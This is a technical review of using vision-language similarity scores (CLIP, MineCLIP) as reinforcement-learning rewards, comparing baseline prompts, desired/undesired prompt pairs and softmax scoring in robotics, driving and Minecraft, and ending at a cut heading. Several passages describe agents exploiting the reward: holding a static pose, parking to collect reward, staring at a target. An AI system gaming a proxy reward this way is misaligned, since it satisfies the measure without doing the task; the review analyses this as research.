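Judging rewards by correlation, as the EPIC distance does, can be misleading. On the faucet task, full projection raised the correlation from −0.291 to 0.084, but the success rate with the direct reward fell from 60.1% to 33.7%.

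Liu and colleagues tested only the extreme values of α, so these results don't contradict the claim that intermediate values work best. Learning from recorded data also doesn't test whether regularization stops an agent from seeking out scenes with misleadingly high scores, because the agent cannot search for new scenes. One would expect a typicality preference to cause most of its harm during such a search.

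### Tests within larger systems

In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the method of Rocamonde and colleagues as a comparison on nine humanoid tasks and ten Meta-World tasks. They added the CLIP reward to each task's own reward and used ViT-H-14, the model size that had failed to teach kneeling. Adding the CLIP reward raised the average return from 257 to 654 on a simple balancing task but lowered it from 648 to 15 on running.

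Luo and colleagues attribute the running result to the use of single images. An agent can get the highest reward by holding whichever pose best matches "running", whereas running requires the legs to alternate. Their experiment compares whole methods and does not isolate the effect of α, but the same problem should arise at any α because goal-baseline regularization also scores one image at a time. Changing α may change which pose gets the highest reward without rewarding continued movement.

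In *Shaping Rewards with Temporal Information to Guide Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Lundgren (2025) kept α at 0.4 and varied the baseline prompt. The thesis starts from LIV, a model whose training was meant to capture progress on tasks, instead of CLIP's standard weights. It adds small networks that learn from the agent's successes and failures. The resulting reward supplements a reward for completing the task.

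Lundgren ran six Meta-World tasks four times each, giving the agent 50 successful episodes to learn from at the start. The success rate was measured over 150 episodes, before the easier runs had all reached 100%. It averaged 40.9% with no model-based reward and 44.5% with the model-based reward but no regularization. Regularization with the generic baseline "robot arm beside table" raised the average to 47.0% or 49.0%, depending on whether the program applied the projection before or after the added networks.

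Those gains are small compared with the effect of making the reward larger. Raising the weight of the unregularized reward from 0.05 to 1 increased the average score from 44.5% to 63.8%. Lundgren tested the regularized versions only at a weight of 0.05. Regularization can also change how widely the reward varies, so some of its gain may have come from a change of scale rather than a better ranking of states.

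Lundgren also tried the regularized image embedding in a different reward, which scores the change from one frame to a later one. The best average was 78.5% with the regularized embedding and 78.2% with the ordinary one. Lundgren concludes that regularization has "little to no benefit" for how quickly the agent learns.

The wording of the baseline made more difference. Lundgren replaced the generic prompt with one tailored to each task, such as "closed door" when the robot had to open a door. The averages fell to 41.9% and 42.6%, below the score without regularization. Lundgren found this surprising, because a tailored prompt should isolate the change that matters. With four runs per task, the drop could be partly due to chance. But the two baselines also involve different comparisons. "Robot arm beside table" describes the setting and fits both success and failure, while "closed door" describes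 the state that the agent is supposed to leave.

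## Rewards from a desired and an undesired description

A baseline like "closed door" or "a car crash" describes something the agent should get away from or avoid. Subtracting the score for "a car crash" is meant to cancel content shared with the desired description, such as the road and the cars, and also to reward the agent for making the scene look less like a crash. With a neutral baseline such as "a humanoid robot", the subtraction is only meant to cancel shared content, not to make the agent look less like a robot.

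If u is the embedding of the undesired description, the score difference is s·g − s·u = s·(g − u). The algebra is the same as for a neutral baseline, but the direction g − u runs from failure to success instead of from the ordinary setting to success. The two descriptions form a contrastive prompt pair. The main examples come from driving, where the desired outcome is hard to describe but the undesired one is easy to describe.

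### Only the undesired description

The simplest design has no desired description at all. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, train a driving agent with the reward

R(state) = 1 − s·u

where u comes from a sentence such as "a collision is happening". They argue that there are infinitely many ways to drive safely, so the words "drive safely" match no particular picture, while a collision has a recognizable look.

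They tested this in Highway-env, a simple simulator that shows traffic from above and lets the agent change lane or speed. For CLIP, they replaced the simulator's coloured rectangles with realistic cars and changed the text to "White car collides with a blue car." A second version feeds the last 30 frames to a video model. In a third, a program calculates the time to collision with each nearby car and writes a warning sentence when that time is short. The language model only compares that sentence with the undesired one.

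One agent in the comparison received the same reward at every step. The table gives the number of runs, out of 17, in which the car survived 30 steps without a collision. All agents trained only in the first setting.

| Reward | 4 lanes, density 2 | 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 5 lanes, density 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Collision text, image | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Collision text, video | 17 | 15 | 14 |
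| Collision text, written warnings | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| Safe-driving text, image | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe-driving text, video | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| Safe-driving text, written warnings | 17 | 13 | 4 |

The constant reward does nearly as well as LORD. The largest gap is 14 successes against 9, for the video version in the densest traffic. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about 7% of the time.

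The likely reason is the 1 in the formula. Suppose that s·u is usually about 0.25, a plausible value for CLIP. The agent then receives about 0.75 per step just for staying on the road. If it crashes at step 10 of 30, it loses 20 steps of reward, or about 15 in total. Lowering s·u by 0.05 at all 30 steps would gain it only 1.5. LORD is therefore close to a constant survival reward with a small adjustment from the language model.

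This also complicates the comparison between the two texts. For the safe-driving text, Ye and colleagues used s·g as the reward. At 0.25 per step, the same crash would reduce the total reward by 5 instead of 15, so switching texts also changed the reward for surviving. A fairer test would add the same constant to both rewards.

The image results support Ye and colleagues' argument about vague goals in one respect. With the safe-driving text, the image agent did worse than the constant reward in all three settings, so the score must have led it to do something harmful. They think it learned to accelerate and ignore collisions.

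### VLM-RL: from two prompts to a target speed

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-RL*, object that a collision text tells the agent what to avoid but gives it nothing to aim for. They pair two prompts:

- desired: "the road is clear with no car accidents"
- undesired: "two cars have collided with each other on the road"

The agent drives in CARLA, a far more detailed simulator, with continuous control of steering, throttle and brake. The program turns the two scores into a reward as follows:

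1. It calculates r = 0.5 s·g − 0.5 s·u. This is half the score difference, so the subtraction weight λ is 1.
2. It clips r to the range from −0.03 to 0 and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1: q = (r + 0.03)/0.03.
3. It sets a target speed of q times the maximum speed.
4. It calculates a speed term, 1 − |speed − target speed| / maximum speed.
5. It multiplies the speed term by three numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how close the car is to the centre of the lane, how well it points along the road, and how steadily it keeps its position.

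The program multiplies this product by a weight and adds it to a reward for completing the task.

For example, if a scene scores 0.20 on the desired text and 0.22 on the undesired text, r is −0.01 and q is about 0.67, so the agent should drive at two thirds of the maximum speed. If it drives at that speed in the centre of the lane, the product is 1. If it stops, the speed term drops to 0.33.

Since r is never above 0 within the clipping range, the reward varies only among scenes where s·u is at least as large as s·g, meaning scenes at least as close to the collision text as to the clear-road text. The agent gets the full target speed when the two similarities are equal, and has to stop only when s·u exceeds s·g by 0.06.

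Huang and colleagues chose this range empirically, which suggests that ordinary driving scenes in CARLA score this way. This may be because the desired text contains the words "car accidents", and CLIP handles the "no" in front of them poorly. Some texts may also score higher than others on almost any image of traffic. The cut-off, rather than the sign of the difference, separates safe scenes from dangerous ones, and it has to be found from data for each combination of prompts, CLIP model and type of image.

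### Theorem 1

Huang and colleagues support the pair with a theorem, in which they assume that the embeddings accurately capture the meaning of images and texts. They conclude that an agent maximizing r will both raise its similarity to the desired text and lower its similarity to the undesired one. Their proof is that r adds the first similarity and subtracts the second, so a state with a larger difference gets a larger reward. This only restates the definition of r. The argument depends entirely on the assumption that the embeddings are accurate, which is in doubt.

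The conclusion is also too strong, because the difference can rise while both scores fall. A state that scores 0.25 on the desired text and 0.20 on the undesired text has a larger difference than one that scores 0.30 and 0.28, although it is less similar to the desired text. In a similar example from the paper, both scores fall as a car leaves the road, and r stays nearly flat. Huang and colleagues attribute this to prompts that mention only collisions.

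More importantly, the agent maximizes a product in which r only sets the target speed, rather than maximizing r itself. A stationary car therefore earns the full speed term whenever the target is zero. In another of the paper's examples, the car stops behind a stationary vehicle, and the final reward is at its highest even though the scene looks more like a collision than the open road did. Stopping there is sensible, but the theorem does not describe this behaviour.

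According to an appendix, the pair makes the reward more robust because r changes by no more than the image embedding does. A single similarity satisfies the same bound, so the bound is no reason to prefer two prompts. Step 2 also undoes the benefit, because it stretches a range of 0.03 to a range of 1 and so makes every change within it 33 times as large.

### The CARLA tests

Huang and colleagues trained each agent for 1 million steps with three seeds and tested the best checkpoint from each run on ten fixed routes. The comparison included LORD, with and without an added reward for speed, and two methods from robotics. VLM-RM is goal-baseline regularization, here with the prompts "a car" and "a car is driving safely". VLM-SR is the method of Baumli and colleagues, which turns scores into a reward of 0 or 1. Two other agents learned without a VLM reward. ChatScene-SAC used a hand-written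 sum of driving terms, and Revolve used reward code that a language model wrote and improved with human feedback.

| Reward | Average speed (km/h) | Route completion | Collision speed (km/h) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RL, both texts | 19.3 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| VLM-RL, collision text only | 19.2 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| VLM-RL, clear-road text only | 19.4 | 0.89 | 1.47 | 0.75 |
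| Revolve | 18.4 | 0.92 | 1.53 | 0.83 |
| ChatScene-SAC | 17.7 | 0.88 | 1.18 | 0.73 |
| LORD with speed reward | 18.9 | 0.87 | 2.80 | 0.67 |
| LORD | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| VLM-RM | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0 |
| VLM-SR | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0 |

VLM-RL did best, and it succeeded on 70% to 100% of routes in four towns where it had not trained. The paper claims a 10.5% lower collision rate and 104.6% more completed routes than the best existing methods. These percentages match the end-of-training results only if the collision rate is compared with Revolve's (0.68 against 0.76) and the number of completed routes with that of LORD plus speed (4.4 against 2.15).

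The agents in the last three rows barely moved, which made some of their safety figures look excellent. During training, LORD had 0.095 collisions per episode, compared with 0.68 for VLM-RL. But its car travelled only about 5 metres per episode, and the paper reports 2,904 collisions per kilometre for it, compared with 2.5 for VLM-RL.

The rules for ending an episode help explain this. An episode ended when the car hit something, strayed more than 3 metres from the centre of the lane, or spent more than 90 seconds below 1 km/h. An untrained agent that tries to drive will soon trigger one of the first two. If it stands still, it collects reward for a minute and a half, and LORD gives a high reward at nearly every step because a parked car on an open road does not look like a crash. The same goes for VLM-RM, because its reward is also positive at every step and a single image of a car driving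 safely can look just like one of a safely stationary car.

This failure also occurred without a language model. Another agent in the comparison received −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and it hardly moved either.

LORD's cars did keep moving in Highway-env, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the simpler simulator and its discrete actions. But the agent with the constant reward seems to have driven at about the lowest speed available. It covered a distance of 610 in 30 steps, or about 20 per step, and the speed reward that Ye and colleagues gave a competing agent starts at a speed of 20. LORD's agent also drove at the lowest speed in CARLA, where that speed was zero.

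### The prompt pair or the vehicle terms?

Unlike LORD, VLM-RL has a second prompt and the vehicle terms. The single-prompt results help separate the effects of these two differences. With the vehicle terms and only one prompt, the success rate was 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the prompt. Adding the other prompt raised it to 0.93.

So the vehicle terms seem to account for most of the rise in success from 0 to 0.93. Adding a speed reward alone brought LORD to 0.67. The remaining gain of 0.16 to 0.18 is useful, and the lower collision speed also suggests an improvement, but the gain is about as large as the effect of a change unrelated to prompts. Success fell from 0.93 to 0.78 when Huang and colleagues gave the driving policy CARLA's built-in overhead view instead of their own version.

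Even the gain from the second text may come partly from calibration. The paper gives only one clipping range, from −0.03 to 0. Similarity to the desired description alone would always lie above this range and set the target to full speed, whatever the scene. LORD's 1 − s·u would do the same. If the single-text versions kept the range, both agents had a fixed target speed. That would fit their nearly identical results, but the two texts could also be about equally informative. Huang and colleagues may also have adjusted the range without mentioning it.

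The missing control is an agent with the vehicle terms, a fixed target speed and no CLIP score. A test of smaller CLIP models comes close to this. In a recorded side collision, the largest model's r fell to −0.14, while the smallest model's stayed at about −0.02 throughout. At −0.02, the target speed is always a third of the maximum. The agent with the smallest model apparently still learned to drive, even though its r hardly changed in a crash. During training, it completed about as many routes and covered about as much distance as the agent with the largest model, but drove more slowly.

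Huang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to capacity. The second-largest model produced an agent that moved at only about 2 km/h, and the third-largest produced the fastest agent, with the most collisions. A fixed clipping range could also cause these differences. If one model's scores mostly lie below −0.03, its agent has to stop, and if another's lie near or above 0, its agent always has to go fast.

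The undesired description can still help. In the side collision, the clear-road score hardly dropped while the cars were touching, so the clear-road text alone would have missed the crash. The collision score rose sharply, which made r fall as it should.

### Harder traffic

In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), Huang and colleagues retrained the same methods in heavier traffic, adding 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles to the 20 cars. LORD, VLM-RM and VLM-SR again had a success rate of 0. VLM-RL's rate fell to 0.40, the same as several rewards written by hand or by a language model, and below the 0.50 of the best hand-written reward.

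VLM-RL's agents collided in only about 10% of these test episodes. Since a collision ends the episode, about half of all episodes must have failed in some other way, such as the car getting stuck or leaving its lane. ChatScene's agent had the same success rate, but all its failures were collisions. So the prompt pair made the car more careful, but the car often didn't reach its destination.

Another experiment shows how much the wording of the prompts matters. Huang and colleagues removed all penalties for collisions and let the episode continue after the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. VLM-RL then had the lowest rate of collisions with vehicles, 0.17 per episode, compared with 0.81 for ChatScene. But it hit pedestrians and riders 608 times during training, more than ChatScene's 556. VLM-RL's two prompts mention only cars and accidents, and the agent seems to have learned to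 avoid little beyond what the undesired text describes.

### Prompts that change with the scene

One remedy is to write a new undesired description when a new danger appears. DriveVLM-RL keeps the fixed pair for the overhead view and adds a second pair for the front camera. When an object detector finds a person, a bicycle, a motorcycle or one of eight kinds of animal, a larger VLM uses the last few frames to write a short description of the risk, such as "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". The program then subtracts this text's score from the clear-road text's score, again with weights of 0.5, and adds the result to r.

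A correct description of the danger matches the image well as long as the danger is in view, even if the car has already stopped. If the match score were used as a direct penalty, the agent would be punished even while it waited for a pedestrian. Here the score only lowers the target speed, so an agent that stops can still earn the full reward.

DriveVLM-RL had a success rate of 0.57, against 0.40 for VLM-RL, and an average collision speed of 1.75 km/h, against 10.09 km/h. It collided more often than VLM-RL, in about 20% of episodes, but this difference is weak evidence because there were only three seeds and the standard deviation was 26 points. Without collision penalties, it hit pedestrians and riders 476 times, with a standard deviation of 176, and drove shorter distances than VLM-RL. Describing the risk probably helps, but by how much is uncertain.

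The new method also widened the clipping range to between −0.1 and 0.2. If the fixed pair still scored between −0.03 and 0, the target speed could vary only from 23% to 33% of the maximum on frames where the detector found nothing. The fixed pair would then have had much less influence than in VLM-RL, which could explain some of the change in behaviour.

Neither version did well in towns where it had not trained. Averaged over four such towns, VLM-RL succeeded on 6.8% of routes and DriveVLM-RL on 5.8%, compared with 14.3% for ChatScene. DriveVLM-RL had the slowest collisions in all four towns. VLM-RL had succeeded in new towns before pedestrians and two-wheelers were added.

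*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) rewrites both descriptions to suit the scene. It starts with a "present" prompt, such as "the car is about to crash", and an "ideal" prompt, such as "no collisions occur". When a new image's embedding is far enough from those of all the stored recent images, a small VLM writes a new pair. The score is again half the image's similarity to the ideal prompt minus half its similarity to the present prompt. Unlike VLM-RL, DriveMind adds this score to the vehicle terms as a separate reward. It also adds a term for how closely the predicted next image matches the ideal prompt.

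This brings back the problem with "closed door". If the present prompt describes the scene accurately, the agent loses reward for being in its current state, even when it is waiting safely for a hazard to pass. The reward for a given scene can also change during training because it depends on the prompts in use.

DriveMind completed 98% of its routes in CARLA at an average of 19.4 km/h. VLM-RL had reported 97% and 19.3 km/h in the same town, so DriveMind's extra components made little difference on these measures. Wasif and colleagues also scored 10,000 frames from real dashboard cameras and found that the scores had nearly the same distribution as in the simulator, with an average shift (Wasserstein distance) of 0.028. If these are unscaled score differences, that shift is nearly as wide as VLM-RL's entire clipping range. Even matching distributions would not show that safer frames got higher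 scores.

### The undesired description as a separate cost

The methods so far combine each pair into a single number, so the agent can offset a worse score on one text with a better score on the other. For example, a gain of 0.02 on the clear-road text makes up for a gain of 0.02 on the collision text. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) keeps the two separate by using constrained reinforcement learning, where the agent maximizes its return while keeping a separate total, the cost, below a budget. It uses desired prompts for extra reward and undesired prompts for a warning about cost.

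A multiplier μ determines how heavily cost counts during training. Normally it rises only after the agent has exceeded its budget, which on a racetrack means after the car has hit the barriers. Tetteh and Fleming add a second term:

μ ← μ + η₁(J − d) + η₂(c − τ)

Here J is the cost per episode, d is the budget, c is the average score on the undesired prompts, τ is a danger threshold, and η₁ and η₂ are step sizes. c is meant to rise as the car approaches a barrier, so that μ can adjust before the collision. The reward score and the cost score are each the average of (similarity + 1)/2 over four prompts.

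Tetteh and Fleming describe VLM-RL's scoring as a softmax that forces the desired and undesired scores to add up to 1. But the VLM-RL paper uses the weighted difference given above, so their comparison with "coupled" scoring does not quite test VLM-RL.

Their main results come from a simulated racing task with a cost budget of 25 per episode. On the hardest track, the new term alone hardly changed the cost, which was 40.2 with it and 40.7 without. Adding a gate that reduces CLIP's influence on ambiguous frames lowered the cost to 22.5. This method had a return of 31.8, while the others that met the budget had returns near zero. Tetteh and Fleming take this as evidence that the car was still racing.

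That return may be misleading. The bonus from the desired prompts has a weight of 0.1, and an episode has 1,000 steps. If the similarity is about 0.25, the bonus is 0.0625 per step, or 62.5 per episode, even if the car never moves. The versions with separate scores and no gate had returns between 63.7 and 64.3 on every track, from the empty one to the one with eight barricades. An agent trained without CLIP had a return of about 1.5. If the reported returns include the bonus, as seems very likely from these figures, they barely measure how well the car drove. The gate would lower the return simply by lowering the bonus.

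The warning term has a similar problem. Tetteh and Fleming set τ to 0.5, and (similarity + 1)/2 is above 0.5 whenever the similarity is positive, which CLIP's similarities nearly always are. Without the gate, the term would raise μ at nearly every update, whether or not the car was near a barrier.

A test in a different driving simulator, MetaDrive, does not depend on the return. At medium difficulty, the share of new episodes whose cost exceeded four times the budget fell from 41% to 26% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 5 to 26 points). Tetteh and Fleming report that the benefit did not appear at the easy or hard levels.

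Keeping the scores separate also loses the cancellation that subtraction provides. The bonus is now a plain similarity reward, so a scene that raises both scores because it is vivid or looks like a typical photograph of a racetrack increases both the bonus and the warning. The gate restores some of the contrast because it depends on the margin between the desired and undesired scores. It predicted danger reasonably well, with an AUC (the chance that a dangerous frame ranks above a safe one) of 0.82 on one track and 0.78 on another. The undesired score alone had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the probability of a collision. The two measures are not directly comparable, but they are consistent with the idea that the margin carries more information about danger than the undesired score alone.

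## Scoring the goal against several alternative descriptions

An undesired description covers one way to fail, and most tasks have many. A robot that should kneel might stand, sit or lie on its side instead. A softmax reward takes in several outcomes at once. The program scores the image against the goal prompt and a list of alternative prompts, and the reward is the goal prompt's share of the total:

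P(goal) = exp(s·g/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s·tⱼ/τ)

The tⱼ are all the prompts on the list, including the goal prompt, and τ is now the temperature, a positive number that sets how strongly the shares react to differences in score. Papers call the shares probabilities because they add up to 1, but a share of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the robot is kneeling. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP and used this formula to classify images. The prompts named the possible classes, and the class with the largest share was the answer.

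### One alternative

With a single alternative u, the formula simplifies to

P(goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/τ)), where Δ = s·g − s·u

This is the logistic function of the score difference divided by the temperature. CLIP learns its temperature during training, and Radford and colleagues stopped 1/τ from rising above 100. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024), every CLIP model in that study had ended up exactly at this limit, with τ = 0.01. A score difference then becomes a share as follows:

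| Score difference | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal prompt's share | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |

The first 0.02 of difference adds 0.38 to the reward, but the reward then saturates, so raising the difference from 0.05 to 0.07 adds less than 0.01.

The softmax ranks single frames exactly as the score difference does, but it can rank whole episodes differently. For example, two frames with differences of 0.02 each have the same total, 0.04, as two frames with differences of 0.06 and −0.02. Their softmax shares add up to 1.76 for the first pair and 1.12 for the second, so the softmax favours the steady pair. A higher temperature evens out the shares, as *To Cool or not to Cool?* (2024) describes, and makes the reward closer to linear in the score difference.

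A fixed offset between the two texts also matters more than before. In VLM-RL, the clear-road text seems to have scored up to 0.06 below the collision text on ordinary driving scenes. At τ = 0.01, the shares for those scenes would range from 0.002 to 0.5. The frames would keep the same order, but nearly all the safe-looking ones with a negative difference would get almost no reward.

### Good photo, bad photo

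Wang, Chan and Loy (2022), in *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images*, directly compared using a single prompt with using a pair. They used CLIP to rate the quality of photographs, not to train an agent, and checked its scores against human ratings. Similarity to one prompt, such as "Good photo.", correlated poorly with the ratings. A softmax over the similarities to "Good photo." and "Bad photo." did much better.

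They attribute the gain to ambiguity. "A rich image" could mean an image full of detail or an image about wealth, and an antonym helps clarify which is meant. The gain could also arise because the comparison cancels out whatever else the photograph shows, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

The final version of the method reached a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.695 on the KonIQ-10k dataset and 0.612 on another. These results depend on a change to the image encoder as well as on the pair. Wang and colleagues removed the part of the encoder that records position so that they could score photographs without resizing them. With the ordinary encoder, the same pair reached only 0.383 on KonIQ-10k.

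The wording mattered about as much. Here are the correlations on KonIQ-10k for the final encoder:

| Template | Adjectives | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| "[text] photo." | Good / Bad | 0.695 |
| "[text] photo." | High definition / Low definition | 0.592 |
| "[text] photo." | High quality / Low quality | 0.537 |
| "There is [text] in the photo." | Good / Bad | 0.214 |
| "A photo of [text]." | Good / Bad | 0.116 |

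"A photo of good" is unnatural English, so the result in the last row is perhaps unsurprising. But "high quality" describes what the raters were judging more closely than "good" does, and it did clearly worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP handles less common adjectives less well. For vaguer qualities such as happy/sad and scary/peaceful, CLIP's choice between two images agreed with people's about 80% of the time.

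A single pair doesn't show why a photo is good, so *Interpretable Image Quality Assessment via CLIP with Multiple Antonym-Prompt Pairs* (2023) uses separate pairs for sharpness, noise and brightness, with prompts such as "This is a good photo because it is sharp." *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) subtracts one antonym's embedding from the other's, scales the result to length 1 and projects the image embedding onto it, without using a softmax. This projection equals the score difference divided by the distance between the two prompt embeddings, which puts closely and distantly worded pairs on a similar scale.

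### Longer lists

With more than one alternative, the share is still a logistic function of a score difference:

P(goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s·g − B)/τ)), where B = τ·log Σ exp(s·aⱼ/τ)

The sum runs over the alternatives aⱼ only. B is a smoothed maximum of their scores. It is never below the highest one, and for n alternatives it exceeds it by at most τ·log n, or 0.022 for nine alternatives at τ = 0.01. The program therefore subtracts roughly the score of whichever alternative fits each frame best, so the list works like a baseline prompt that changes from frame to frame. Anything that raises all the scores by the same amount cancels, as it does with a pair.

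Adding an alternative can only raise B, so it can only lower the reward. The reason to add one is that it may lower the reward much more for some frames than for others.

Baumli and colleagues used such a list in VLM-SR. After each action, the program computes the goal prompt's share for the new frame and gives a reward of 1 if the share exceeds a threshold β, and 0 otherwise. The program draws the alternatives at random from other tasks that the agent can achieve in the same environment. It keeps them fixed throughout training, because redrawing them would change the reward for an identical frame.

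In terms of scores, the agent succeeds when

s·g − B > τ·log(β/(1 − β))

At τ = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the goal prompt has to score 0.022 above B. This requires a lead of 0.022 over a single alternative, or 0.044 over each of nine equally scored alternatives. The paper does not give τ, β or the number of alternatives, so its margin is unknown.

Baumli and colleagues tested the reward in two environments. In Playhouse, a simulated home seen in first person, the agent had to find an object, lift it, or put it down next to another object. In the Android environment, it had to open an app, either from a set of ten common ones or from a larger set that added fifty less familiar ones. The agents learned only from the CLIP reward, and the researchers tracked the true reward on goals held out from training.

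The true reward rose along with the CLIP reward. There was a systematic gap between the two, but Baumli and colleagues did not see the true reward fall while the CLIP reward kept rising, at least within their training budget. Larger models gave better rewards. On recorded Playhouse episodes, going from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters improved precision (the share of rewards that were correct) at a given recall (the share of successes that earned a reward). The agents' true returns also improved with model size. The paper reports accuracy only as curves over all thresholds. It also doesn't compare the softmax with plain similarity, so we can't tell how much the alternatives contributed to the good results.

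The threshold helps training because a bizarre frame with an enormous score gets no more reward than an ordinary success, so the agent gains nothing by raising the score further. But the agent gets no sign of progress below the threshold, which may be part of why VLM-SR's car barely moved in the driving tests. A single frame that passes by mistake is also enough to end the episode with a full reward. If 1% of frames passed by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, 63% of 100-step episodes would contain at least one. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure would be lower for an agent that acts at random, but training steers an agent towards frames that pass by mistake.

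### MineCLIP and the chance level

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, used a softmax reward in the game Minecraft. They adapted CLIP to short video clips with 640,000 pairs of snippets and transcripts from YouTube, and called the result MineCLIP. Its reward is

R = max(P(goal) − 1/N, 0)

where N is the number of prompts and 1/N is the share that each would get if they all scored the same. For the task "shear a sheep", the alternatives include "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". If those four prompts were the whole list, a share of 0.7 would earn 0.45, and any share below 0.25 would earn nothing.

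Fan and colleagues compared this with using the share itself as the reward. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Share minus 1/N, never below 0 | Share alone |
|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 8.6 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.1 |

These are large effects for such a small change, though the first figure had a standard deviation of 37 points. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best when episodes have a fixed length, so the subtraction can't be the whole explanation. The cut-off at zero does change the reward's shape, because it removes differences between shares that are all below chance, which Fan and colleagues regard as too uncertain to use.

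Early endings probably matter as well. A sheep-hunting episode ended as soon as the agent killed any animal, so a successful hunt meant giving up all later rewards. With four prompts, an uninformative frame has a share of about 0.25, and the agents discounted later rewards by only 1% per step. Continuing to wander could therefore be worth up to 25 in total discounted reward. The agents also got a reward for actual success in these tasks, which gave them a reason to complete the hunt. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the subtraction, the cut-off and early endings.

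Scoring the goal against alternative descriptions does not help if the model cannot recognize the scene. With the original CLIP in place of MineCLIP, the agents never succeeded at any of the eight tasks that the game itself could check. On one of those tasks, fighting a spider, agents rewarded only for success succeeded 47.8% of the time. Fan and colleagues suspect that CLIP failed because Minecraft's animals look too unlike real ones.

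Even MineCLIP's reward could be exploited when the target object stayed still. An agent that had to find a portal could stare at it from a distance and collect the reward at every step. For tasks like this, Fan and colleagues rewarded the change in the share from one step to the next. Without discounting, those changes add up to the last share minus the first, so the agent gains nothing by staring. Rewarding the change failed on the animal tasks, where success rates were between 0 and 7.6%.

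### What the list leaves out

The choice of alternatives determines what the reward tests. If the goal is "lift the cup" and every alternative is about lifting some other object, the goal prompt can get nearly the whole share as soon as the cup fills the picture, whether or not the agent has lifted it, because the prompts differ only in the object. Adding "a cup on the table" as an alternative would test for the lifting. MineCLIP's list for the sheep is better because it includes "hunt a sheep", which has the right animal but the wrong action.

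An outcome that no prompt describes can score even higher than the goal. In this invented example, the goal prompt is "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the alternatives describe the robot standing and lying down. The middle columns give each image's similarity to each prompt, and τ is 0.01.

| Image shows | Kneeling | Standing | Lying down | Sitting | Reward, first three prompts | Reward, all four |
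|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Standing | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sitting | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

For the kneeling image, the three-prompt reward is 1/(1 + e⁻² + e⁻³) = 0.84. The standing robot correctly gets almost no reward. But the sitting robot gets 0.91, more than the kneeling one, because it looks even less like standing or lying down. Plain similarity would have correctly ranked the kneeling robot above the sitting one.

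Adding a prompt for sitting solves this, but it also lowers the kneeling robot's reward to 0.76. With a threshold of 0.8, kneeling would no longer count as a success, so the threshold has to be adjusted when the list of prompts changes.

A frame can also get a high share without matching the goal description well. A frame showing a blank wall would also get 0.91 if it scored 0.15 on kneeling and 0.12 on each of the two alternatives.

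A designer can't list everything, so it would help if the model's confidence dropped when the right description was missing. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 50,000 photographs from 1,000 classes. Each photograph was classified twice, first with the full list of class names and then with the correct name removed, so that every second-round answer was wrong. CLIP gave a correct first-round answer a higher softmax share than a wrong second-round answer 79.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for raw cosine similarity. Comparing against other prompts therefore helps to spot a missing outcome, but not nearly enough to be reliable. With a threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct answers, only 46.2% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 38% if every answer were accepted.

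They also tried catch-all prompts made of random letters. Adding 2,500 of these to CLIP's list caught about 15,000 of the 50,000 images whose class was missing, but accuracy on the full list fell from 62.1% to 57.3%. Adding more real class names made both detection and accuracy worse. These numbers may not carry over to a reward, which uses a far shorter list, and the results could be worse because the agent searches for high rewards.

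A neutral baseline prompt might be a better catch-all than random letters, because it fits every state the robot can reach. In the example with three prompts, suppose "a humanoid robot" scores 0.27 on both the kneeling and the sitting image. Adding it lowers the reward to 0.64 for kneeling and 0.48 for sitting, which restores the right order without anyone having to anticipate sitting.

The most useful alternatives are near misses, but they are also the hardest for CLIP to distinguish from the goal. Radford and colleagues had CLIP choose captions for 515 surveillance images from lists of at least six, and it was right 91.8% of the time. When they added a caption that was nearly right, such as "parking lot with red car" for a lot with a white car, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the near miss for 40.7% of the images. A reward based on the original lists would have rewarded either car,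 but adding the near miss would often have left an agent that had found the right car unrewarded. For the humanoid's crossed arms, adding "a humanoid robot standing with its arms at its sides" would probably keep the goal prompt's share near one half regardless of the arms' position.

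## Using the starting scene or an unprompted prediction as the baseline

A method can replace the text baselines described so far with the first image of the episode, or with the prediction a model makes without a goal prompt. The first image shows the actual table, lighting and camera angle, which a text like "a robot gripper and a red cube on a table" describes only roughly. Whether the first image changes what the agent learns depends on where it enters the formula.

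### Two differences, one of them constant

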